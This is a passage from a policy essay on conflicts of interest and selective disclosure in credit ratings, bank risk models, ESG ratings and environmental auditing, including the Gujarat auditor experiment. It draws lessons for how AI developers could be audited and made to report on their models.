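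Annual lending in subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there were few records of how these loans performed in bad times. The rating agencies still graded securities built on them using a scale that makes fine distinctions. In Fitch's figures for corporate bonds, the whole investment-grade range covers default rates from 0.02% to 0.75% a year. The agencies were treating what Knight called uncertainty, where the odds can't be measured, as if it were risk, where they can.

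On a call in March 2007, an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its model. Fitch mentioned borrowers' credit scores and the assumption that house prices would keep rising as they had for 50 years. If prices stayed flat for long, Fitch said, the model would start to break down. If they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach AA or AAA securities. Fitch seems to have answered frankly, but by then investors had been buying securities for years based on their ratings.

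The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes how foreign investors looking for something almost as safe as US government debt bought these AAA securities. According to its final report (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

### Ratings above the agency's own model

A wrong assumption about house prices could have been an honest mistake. To look for problems other than honest mistakes, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the share of each CDO that one of the three big agencies rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model would allow. It uses the agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

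An earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), reports that under the agency's model an average of 63.4% of a deal qualified for an AAA rating, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. It went above the model's figure in 84% of deals, with the largest increases where the model's results were weakest. In the lowest fifth of deals, the agency added 26.8 percentage points to the model's 42.6%, while deals in the top fifth got almost nothing extra. Some of this pattern would also appear if the agency had ignored its model and rated about three quarters of every deal AAA, but that would hardly excuse the agency.

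Analysts are supposed to use judgement, and the agencies said they considered things the model left out, such as the manager's experience or outside insurance. These factors explained very little of the adjustments. If the analysts had known something useful, the deals they favoured should have done better than the model predicted, but deals with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded by July 2009. Griffin and Tang can't rule out an unrecorded reason for the adjustments, but it would have to be one that made the ratings less accurate.

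Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had departed from its published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default limit for AA. From about April 2007, new deals met the published AAA limit, but the agency kept using the looser limit in its follow-up reports on older deals. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser limit, they found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In their 2009 draft, they value the difference at about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

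The effect of incentives on ratings is hard to separate from honest error, but Griffin and Tang (2011) came close in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* by comparing two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. One department rated new deals and the other monitored them afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions about the same securities, and the deals it treated most generously were more likely to be downgraded later. If the agency had simply misunderstood the mortgage market, both departments should have made the same mistake.

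### Shopping for ratings

Ratings can be inflated even when the agencies are honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) present a model in which agencies give an issuer unbiased estimates and the issuer publishes only the best one. The issuer gains little from choosing when a security is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but gains more as securities become more complex and the estimates differ more.

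The bias is the same as with hand-picked test results, except that the issuer chooses among examiners instead of tests. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher of two estimates is 0.06 too high on average. With a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two is 0.56 too high and the highest of three is 0.85 too high. Trusting buyers overpay, and more competition among agencies makes this worse in this model because the issuer has more opinions to choose from.

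In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model rating agencies that are willing to inflate ratings. An agency weighs the fee for a generous rating against the business it will lose if the security fails and buyers stop believing it. Suppose the fee is 2 and the agency's future business is worth 30. If the chance of being exposed by a failure is 20%, inflating has an expected cost of 6, so the agency rates honestly. In a boom, when failures are rare, the chance might be 5% and the expected cost only 1.5, so the agency inflates. Buyers also tend to be more trusting in booms, which makes inflating more profitable, so an agency's reputation protects them least when they are most inclined to rely on it.

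The evidence for ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined about 30,000 tranches that banks had packed into CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. After controlling for the year of issue and type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than tranches with three. Shopping would produce this gap, since an issuer who shows only one rating may have rejected others. Among AAA tranches, the gap between those with one rating and those with three was 13.8 points. The gap between those with one and those with two was about 8 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

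In the raw figures, by contrast, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often, at 12.8% for those with one rating, 16.2% with two and 21.8% with three. Securities that were harder to assess may have needed more ratings, which is one reason to prefer the controlled comparison. More than 80% of the tranches had at least two ratings, so hiding a bad rating can't account for most of the collapse.

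A second rating may also have been weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. This fits catering better than pure shopping. In catering, an agency that expects to lose a client to a more lenient rival can match the rival's leniency. Both grades then appear on the prospectus, and buyers take the agreement as confirmation.

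Issuers could also design securities to suit the agencies' rating models. The agencies gave away their rating software, so banks often knew the probable result before requesting a rating and could adjust the tranches until the deal just passed. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite evidence that Moody's diversity requirements once led CDO managers to buy securities from sectors they would not otherwise have chosen. An AI developer with a copy of an evaluator's test could similarly adjust its system until it just passed.

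### Banks that estimated their own risk

Credit ratings came from a third party, but the second Basel accord let large banks, with their supervisors' approval, set their capital using their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. Under its formula for a typical company loan, an estimate of 2% requires about $9.20 of capital per $100 lent, and an estimate of 1% requires about $7.40. Lowering the estimate from 2% to 1% therefore cuts the required capital by about a fifth, even if the borrower is no safer. This is the closest parallel in finance to rewarding an AI developer for its own account of how predictable its models are.

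German banks moved their loans from a standard formula to their own risk models in stages, so for a time they had loans under both. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares the two groups. The banks underestimated default rates for loans under their own models, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in a 2016 version of the study. These loans defaulted more often than those under the formula, but the banks held less capital against them. The recession alone can't explain the difference, since both groups of loans went through it.

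The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models. This is the study's most telling result, because it suggests they knew these borrowers were riskier and allowed for that when their own money was at stake, while reporting a lower risk to the regulator. An outsider could look for a similar gap at an AI company, for example by comparing its published claims about a model with the precautions it takes when its own staff use the model.

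Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found similar behaviour in bank trading. Banks report a "value at risk" for their trading, the daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. A lower figure lets them hold less capital. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* counts how often actual losses exceeded the reported figure, and finds more such days in the quarter after a bank's own capital had fallen. The problem was worse when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were less informative at the times when outsiders most needed them.

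Both studies depend on having plenty of outcomes. A trading desk has about 250 daily results a year, so losses should exceed an accurate 99% loss limit on two or three days, and the Basel rules raise a bank's capital requirement if they exceed it on five or more. A loan book produces defaults every year. But if an AI developer estimates the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance is 1 in 100, a decade without a disaster is still about 90% likely, compared with about 99% if the estimate were right. Regulators would have almost no way to catch the error by counting disasters.

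### Was it the incentives?

The best objection to this account is that the same agencies' ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better, even though issuers paid for those too. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that in 2002, during a wave of corporate bankruptcies, Moody's downgraded about 30% of the corporate bonds it rated, by an average of 1.8 notches (steps on the rating scale). Structured securities downgraded in the first nine months of 2008 fell by an average of 5.6 notches. If payment by issuers were enough to make ratings unreliable, corporate ratings should have failed as badly.

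Corporate bonds are simpler to rate than structured products, however. The agencies had decades of default records for them and could grade each company separately, without estimating how thousands of loans would default together. Structured products also brought in more revenue. They accounted for 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, against 32% from corporate bonds, and the three agencies' combined revenue roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, according to a hearing statement from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The comparison suggests that a conflict of interest does most damage when a product is new, complicated and lucrative, as advanced AI models are.

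Honest error also mattered. Moody's admitted in 2008 that a bug in one of its models had mistakenly given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (Weill, 2010), given to the Inquiry Commission by the head of the team that monitored Moody's mortgage securities, said that in early 2007 Moody's had believed these securities had enough protection. Senate investigators disputed how innocent this was, and released internal documents showing, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported, that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market. The emails the press favored, including one analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", were a handful of the more than two million that the SEC examined.

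Error and incentives probably worked together. The mistaken belief that house prices would keep rising explains why all the agencies failed at once, and it explains the largest losses better than ratings shopping does. But that belief doesn't explain why one agency adjusted upward in 84% of deals, or why its two departments disagreed in ways that favoured sales. An agency that earned its fees from AAA ratings also had little reason to look hard for the error.

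Investors, rather than issuers, could pay for ratings, as they once did. Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies* quotes Partnoy as saying that agencies relied on subscriptions until the 1970s, but that by the mid-2000s about 90% of their revenue came from issuers. Investors are reluctant to pay for a rating that others can copy, though, and a rating that a regulator relies on has to be public. Investors also don't always want strict ratings. A bank that can hold less capital against AAA securities, or a fund manager who may buy nothing else, can gain from a generous rating as much as the issuer does.

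Adding more rating agencies would not necessarily help. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that even corporate ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative after Fitch became a serious competitor. A third party could instead choose the examiner and set the fee, an arrangement researchers have tested with auditors in a randomised experiment.

### What the reforms changed

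In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress targeted the regulatory licence directly by requiring federal agencies to replace ratings in their rules. The Act also created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC. Bank regulators went furthest in reducing reliance on ratings. American banks may still consult them, but must also do and document their own checks, with more work for complicated securities.

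*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) concludes that the Dodd-Frank reforms of the rating agencies failed overall. State laws and foreign rules still referred to ratings, and many institutions kept using them mechanically. The new SEC office overseeing the agencies found faults every year but mostly did not name the agency responsible, so the findings damaged nobody's reputation. Congress tried to make the agencies liable for bad ratings in the same way as other experts, but the SEC undid that provision. Dodd-Frank also left issuers paying for their own ratings. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims that it had defrauded investors, and Moody's settled in 2017, but Partnoy thinks the settlements had little effect. Partnoy is a longtime critic of the agencies, but their continued market position is not in dispute.

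Threatening the agencies with penalties may have backfired. Partnoy cites a study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, which found that after Dodd-Frank the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. An agency that fears punishment for optimism can protect itself by lowering all its ratings, which makes it look more careful without making it better at telling good debt from bad.

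In 1999, Partnoy proposed replacing ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders demand from a risky borrower. Spreads move faster than ratings, but they would not have protected investors in CDOs. Coval and colleagues found that the spreads on senior tranches were also much too low, partly because buyers had relied on the ratings when they decided what to pay.

In 2017, the Basel Committee chose a cruder remedy for banks' own models. It set a floor on risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate a bank's required capital. A bank that uses its own models can't have a total below 72.5% of the figure under the standard formulas. This limits what a bank can gain by understating its risk, so supervisors don't have to prove that it has done so. But the floor also applies to honest banks. A bank whose loans are much safer than the standard formulas assume still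 can't get its total more than 27.5% below the standard figure, so it has less reason to make its lending any safer.

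## ESG disclosure and ESG ratings

Credit rating agencies get most of their fees from the borrowers they grade, whereas investors pay for most environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. That removes one conflict of interest, but ESG ratings are still unreliable because nobody has settled what they should measure. Companies also choose much of what they disclose to the raters. Researchers have compared some of the carbon disclosures with the companies' actual emissions.

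### How raters build a rating

An ESG rating starts with dozens or hundreds of indicators. Some describe policies, such as whether a company has a plan to cut its emissions, and others describe outcomes, such as how much it emits or how many of its workers are injured. Much of the information comes from the company's own reports. The rater sorts the indicators into categories, scores the company in each one, and combines the scores.

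Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, worked out how six large raters do this. They found that a weighted sum comes close to reproducing each rater's results:

R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

R is the rating, each C is the company's score in one category, and each w is the weight the rater seems to give that category. The formula accounts for 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the rater.

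Some raters seem to reward policies and reporting more than results. Sustainalytics gives greenhouse gas policies an estimated weight of 0.086 and the emissions themselves 0.048. At Refinitiv the weights are 0.047 and 0.002, while the quality of a company's reporting gets 0.107. Three of the six raters recorded environmental fines, and the estimated weight is zero at all three. These are statistical estimates, so a zero may mean only that fines add nothing once the other scores are known. Still, a company that wanted a better rating from Refinitiv would probably gain more by improving its reporting than by cutting its emissions.

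A better ESG rating can make a company more valuable. By 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion between them had promised to take ESG information into account, and many ESG funds favour companies with high scores. If more people are willing to hold a company's shares, they may accept a lower return on them, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. For example, a company that will pay its owners $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million to investors who require an 8% return and $133 million to investors who require 7.5%.

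The size of this benefit depends on how much money investors allocate based on the ratings. If only a few investors avoid polluters, others will buy the shares at nearly the same price. The benefit also depends on whether the ratings agree, since a company gains less from pleasing one rater if another marks it down.

### Why the raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

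Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories to find out why the raters disagreed. They separated three causes: raters may cover different subjects (scope), measure the same subject differently (measurement), or give it different importance (weight).

Suppose two raters each judge a company on labour practices and emissions, and count both equally. The first gives it 80 for labour because staff turnover is low. The second gives it 20 because employees have filed many lawsuits. If both give it 60 for emissions, its ratings are 70 and 40, and the whole gap comes from measuring labour practices differently. If the second rater also scores the company 10 for lobbying and counts the three subjects equally, its rating falls to 30, and the added subject accounts for the extra 10 points of disagreement.

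In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Raters could therefore agree on the importance of every subject and still disagree almost as much. The split was similar with data from 2017 and with a different list of categories. Raters disagreed even about whether the same person was both chair and chief executive, with a correlation of 0.59 between their assessments. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

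Some of the disagreement came from raters' general impressions of companies. A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, even after allowing for the company and the category. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suspect that it arises partly from how agencies organise their work, for instance if one analyst scores a company in every category.

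ESG ratings can disagree without all being bad, because investors care about different things. A fund worried about climate change has no reason to want the same rating as one worried about boardroom pay. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain useful information about share returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a single target to manipulate. But *Aggregate Confusion* identifies a benefit in standardising the data companies disclose, which is closer to what Tomei and colleagues propose for AI.

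### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* (2022) that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The pattern also appeared when they followed the same company over time, so differences between secretive and open companies do not fully explain it. It appeared again when they compared companies that had just become subject to mandatory disclosure rules with companies that had not, which makes it more likely that disclosure caused the disagreement.

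Raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. This makes sense because a rater can simply check whether a policy exists but has to interpret an outcome. If a mining company reports three deaths among 50,000 workers, one rater may compare that with the industry average and another may regard any death as a failure. If the company reports nothing, both may make the same rough guess.

A developer may look more predictable if it publishes a policy, which outsiders can all mark as present, than if it publishes detailed outcomes, which may leave them less sure what to think. Investors also learn little from raters' agreement about a company that discloses nothing, since the raters may all lack the same information.

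A common reporting format would probably help somewhat, because raters disagree more about comparable companies when those companies report on different things. But Christensen and colleagues' results are a reason not to judge a disclosure rule by whether it makes outsiders agree.

### What ESG funds bought

Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined whether ESG funds held companies that behaved better. They compared the holdings of 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG-oriented between 2010 and 2018 with those of 2,428 other funds run by the same institutions in the same years. They judged the companies by their violations of federal law and carbon emissions, so the comparison did not depend on ESG scores.

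Companies in the ESG funds broke labour laws more often than those in the other funds and paid larger environmental penalties, although they did not break environmental laws significantly more often. They did somewhat better on consumer protection. Their direct emissions were about the same, but their indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and purchased electricity, were higher. The ESG funds also charged higher fees and earned lower returns.

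Yet these companies had higher ESG scores. Scores were higher when a company published more ESG information and when it disclosed its emissions at all, but they did not rise when the disclosed emissions were low relative to revenue or fall when the company broke the law. This is the clearest case of investors rewarding disclosure regardless of its content, and a score that counts how much AI developers publish could have the same fault.

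Part of this has innocent explanations. ESG funds held 27% more technology stocks than the other funds, though the main comparisons adjusted for that. The median labour penalty was under $20,000, so many violations were minor, and some fund managers may care only about ESG problems that threaten profits. None of these explains why the scores did not reflect companies' published emissions figures.

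Companies held by funds with Morningstar's low-carbon label had lower direct emissions per dollar of revenue, as expected, since Morningstar awards the label partly on emissions. But they had no better record on environmental violations, which the label doesn't measure.

Public promises were no better a guide to companies' conduct than ESG scores. Columbia Business School describes related research which found that companies that signed a Business Roundtable pledge to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders broke environmental and labour laws more often than similar companies that hadn't signed. The signers' conduct did not improve afterwards.

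### Reporting cuts while emissions rose

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) looks for truthful greenwashing in a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions that the US Department of Energy ran under a 1992 law. The department promised participants recognition from customers, shareholders and officials. Companies also hoped that a future climate law would give them credit for early reductions.

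The rules let a company report on its whole business or only on selected projects. It could measure a reduction against its past emissions or against an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted, and it could report lower emissions per unit of output instead of lower total emissions. Suppose an electric utility closes an old boiler, saving 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and opens a coal plant that emits 3 million. Its annual emissions rise by 2 million tonnes, but it can truthfully report a cut of 1 million by reporting only on the boiler.

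American utilities must also report their fuel use to a federal regulator, from which anyone can estimate their emissions. Kim and Lyon therefore compared the two records for 98 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003. The participants as a group reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. According to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*, which covered an early version of the study, emissions rose at about 60% of participating companies but tended to fall at non-participants.

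So the silent companies had the better record, and buyers who treated silence as bad news, as they do in the unravelling argument, would have favoured the wrong utilities. Lyon gave some reasons for the cleaner companies' silence in slides presented at a government meeting and reproduced in EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011). These companies' revenue was about 30% of the participants', so possible credits may not have been worth the effort. They already emitted less per unit of electricity and had fewer cuts left to make. They also faced more pressure from environmental groups, which could accuse them of greenwashing if they joined.

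Cleaner companies may have chosen not to join, so the raw comparison can't show that the registry made anyone pollute more. Kim and Lyon also matched participants with non-participants that had seemed equally likely to join, and found no significant effect on emissions per unit of electricity. The registry seems to have given companies recognition without changing what they did.

In 2006 the department began to require reports on a company's total emissions, explaining that nobody could judge the significance of individual reductions without that figure. The reform may not last. As Lewis (2025), in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, describes, the department proposed in 2025 to rescind the rules on reporting, independent verification and its own review. (Lewis works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that supported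 the proposal.)

### Many indicators, little of the harm

A company can also report its total for each pollutant but leave out the worst pollutants. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou studied this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Their measure is

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental harm those indicators represent

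In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel illustrate the measure with a railway company that has 27 relevant pollutants and discloses 22. Those 22 are 81% of the indicators but cause only 51% of the company's environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company looks more open than it is, while a negative one means it has disclosed its worst pollutants first.

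In the draft, Marquis and Toffel report that companies doing more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company that did one standard deviation more damage had a selectivity score about 0.1 lower. They attribute this to heavy polluters expecting activists and journalists to check their reports. As evidence, they cite a larger difference between heavy and light polluters in countries with more environmental groups and stronger civil liberties. Companies listed on foreign stock exchanges were also less selective.

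In both studies, companies were more careful about flattering disclosures when somebody was likely to check them, though the results look like opposites. In the greenhouse gas registry, the bigger emitters tended to join and report only their successes, but the utilities that joined faced less pressure from environmental groups than those that stayed out.

The draft's average scores are slightly negative, at −0.11 for companies with a foreign listing and −0.05 for the rest. The typical company's disclosures therefore covered slightly more of its harm than their number would suggest, so the draft does not show that most companies disclose selectively. One reason may be that greenhouse gases are the main source of damage in many industries, and a company that reports only those gets a negative score. A company that discloses nothing scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything, so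 the measure can detect misleading reports but not secrecy.

The damage figures are also estimates. The data firm Trucost took each company's revenue in up to a few dozen industries, estimated the pollution that such business usually causes, and multiplied it by published estimates of its cost to society. The finding about heavy polluters may therefore partly reflect the industries those companies work in, even though the analysis adjusted for each company's main industry.

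### When compulsory reporting worked

The best evidence for disclosure comes from laws that require it. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release. According to the EPA meeting record, companies' share prices fell when the government first published the figures in 1989, and the companies with the largest falls then cut their releases more than others in their industries. But as releases at the factories fell, companies sent more waste elsewhere, so part of the improvement may have come from moving the waste.

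Carbon reporting produced similar cuts. In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies' emissions with those of other European companies, before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant loss of profit margin.

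Tomar (2023) studied an American programme that makes thousands of industrial facilities measure and report their emissions. The facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public, probably because they could compare themselves with their peers. For example, a cement plant that emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement may learn for the first time that its competitors emit only 0.8. Companies also seem to have worried that future laws would make it expensive to be among the worst emitters. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect, so the cuts probably did not come from managers discovering waste in their own plants.

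Unlike ESG ratings, the mandatory programmes required companies to report a physical quantity, calculated by a common method. Poor performers therefore could not stay silent, and outsiders could compare a company's figures with those of similar companies. The voluntary registry also counted tonnes of greenhouse gas, but it let companies choose which tonnes to count, so reporting a physical quantity is not enough on its own.

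None of the studies tested these features one at a time. Tomar's results are the best evidence for comparison with peers, but its effect depends on what companies want to be known for. *ESG*, an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites Downar and colleagues among the successes of disclosure and executive pay among its failures. Publishing what executives earn has done little to reduce their pay, although anyone can compare those figures too. Managers may be embarrassed to learn that a rival company emits less, but they may ask for a raise if they learn that its managers earn more. AI developers might likewise respond to published figures on computing power by trying to catch up with their rivals.

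The same essay points out that ESG data have mostly recorded companies' activities instead of outcomes. An AI developer's safety training courses and policy documents are also activities. Requiring developers to report them could lead to more courses and documents without making AI systems safer.

### What the European Union requires of raters

European Union law regulates ESG raters but does not prescribe their methods. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which applies from July 2026, firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU need approval, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. They must publish information about their methods, data sources and main assumptions. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance factors into one rating must disclose the weight of each.

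Raters must also manage conflicts of interest. A firm that issues ESG ratings can't sell consulting services to investors or companies, though a separate company in the same group can. Without this rule, a rater could mark a company down and then charge it for advice, even when investors pay for the ratings.

Perhaps the most useful requirement is that raters state whether a rating covers the financial risks a company faces, its effects on people and the environment, or both. A coastal factory with good flood defences might score well on financial risk while polluting the river beside it. AI ratings would need the same distinction, since investors don't bear all the harm a model can cause.

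Berg and colleagues found that weights contributed least to the disagreement among raters, so publishing the weights will not make the raters agree. Publishing methods and data sources should help more, because investors can then see when a score depends on policies rather than outcomes. But raters can still choose a poor measure as long as they describe it.

### What AI developers could report

The carbon programmes dealt with a quantity that is unusually easy to measure and add up. A power company can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, or measure them in the chimney. A tonne does the same damage to the climate whichever plant it comes from, so emissions from different plants can be added together.

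Some AI harms can be counted too. A law could require developers to report how many files their coding agents wrongly delete per million jobs, using the same definitions and including every product. Competitors could then compare their rates, much as industrial plants do. The incidents would differ in severity, and users would have to notice them, but the records could be similar enough to accident statistics to be useful.

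Nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer publishes 18 of its 20 safety tests, and the two it leaves out concern dangers that make up 60% of the expected harm. By Marquis and Toffel's measure, it would score 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, far worse than the railway. But to calculate this, an outsider would need to know about all 20 tests and have an estimate of the harm from the dangers each one concerns. For pollution, Trucost could take such estimates from national registries and published research, including a figure of $31 per tonne of greenhouse gas. No comparable set of estimates exists for AI dangers, and the developer itself may not know about the worst ones.

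Researchers would also struggle to learn whether an AI disclosure law had reduced the danger. They could detect an 8% cut in emissions because companies emit something every year. If a law cut each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.92%, researchers would need to observe more than 100,000 developers under the law and as many without it for a year before the difference was likely to stand out from chance.

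## Experiments on disclosure and on who pays the auditor

Historical records seldom show whether a wrong report came from a conflict of interest or an honest mistake. Before 2008, for example, issuers paid the rating agencies, but the agencies also misjudged house prices. Companies that volunteer information may also have differed from the rest before they disclosed anything. Experiments avoid both problems by randomly choosing which auditors work under new rules, or which buyers see a label. If the groups then behave differently, the new rules or the label are probably the reason.

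### Auditing factories in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on who pays the auditor. The team worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, a court ruling had required Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around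 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
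- Auditors got their money from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these back-checks.

In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

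Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler), and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have found the same cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

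The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that recording a routine pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting an unusually low reading. Anyone who relied on the audits would therefore have thought the plants cleaner and more alike than they were.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Auditors still misreported some results, placing 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

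In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it had been assigned at random and paid from the pool. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement, since these firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution. The comparison holds the examiner's competence fixed and changes only the terms of the work, and the history of credit ratings mostly lacks evidence of this kind.

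About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

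The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report, so it had little reason to clean up.

### Which of the changes mattered

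The experiment can't show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new system got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that each depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

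The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a downward trend. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of them, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. Neither comparison is randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

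The Gujarat experiment therefore provides little support for a reform that adopts only one part. For example, a government might tax AI developers to pay for audits but let each developer pick its auditor. The developer would no longer pay the auditor directly, but it would still decide whether to hire the auditor again.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the full package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

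### How people read silence

Better audits make existing reports more truthful, but voluntary disclosure also depends on how people interpret a missing report. In the unravelling theorem, sellers disclose almost everything because buyers assume the worst about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people make this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then had to act on what they knew.

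Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to interpret silence generously, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose the hidden information is a quality score from 1 to 5, the receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be high. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. The average score of silent senders is then 1.5 (if all scores are equally common), so receivers overestimate it by one point. These senders are responding correctly to the receivers' guesses, and will keep staying silent until receivers guess lower.

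Insurers and government departments get little feedback on how they interpret an AI developer's silence, because they rarely find out what its unpublished tests showed. A lender with thousands of borrowers, by contrast, soon learns what it means when an applicant leaves part of a form blank. Receivers in the laboratory also knew that a silent sender had something to disclose, whereas a silent developer may never have run the test.

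### Labels on AI systems

When labels are compulsory, buyers don't have to guess what a missing label means. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* examines how well people use such labels. In the experiment, 330 online participants each made 30 decisions about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

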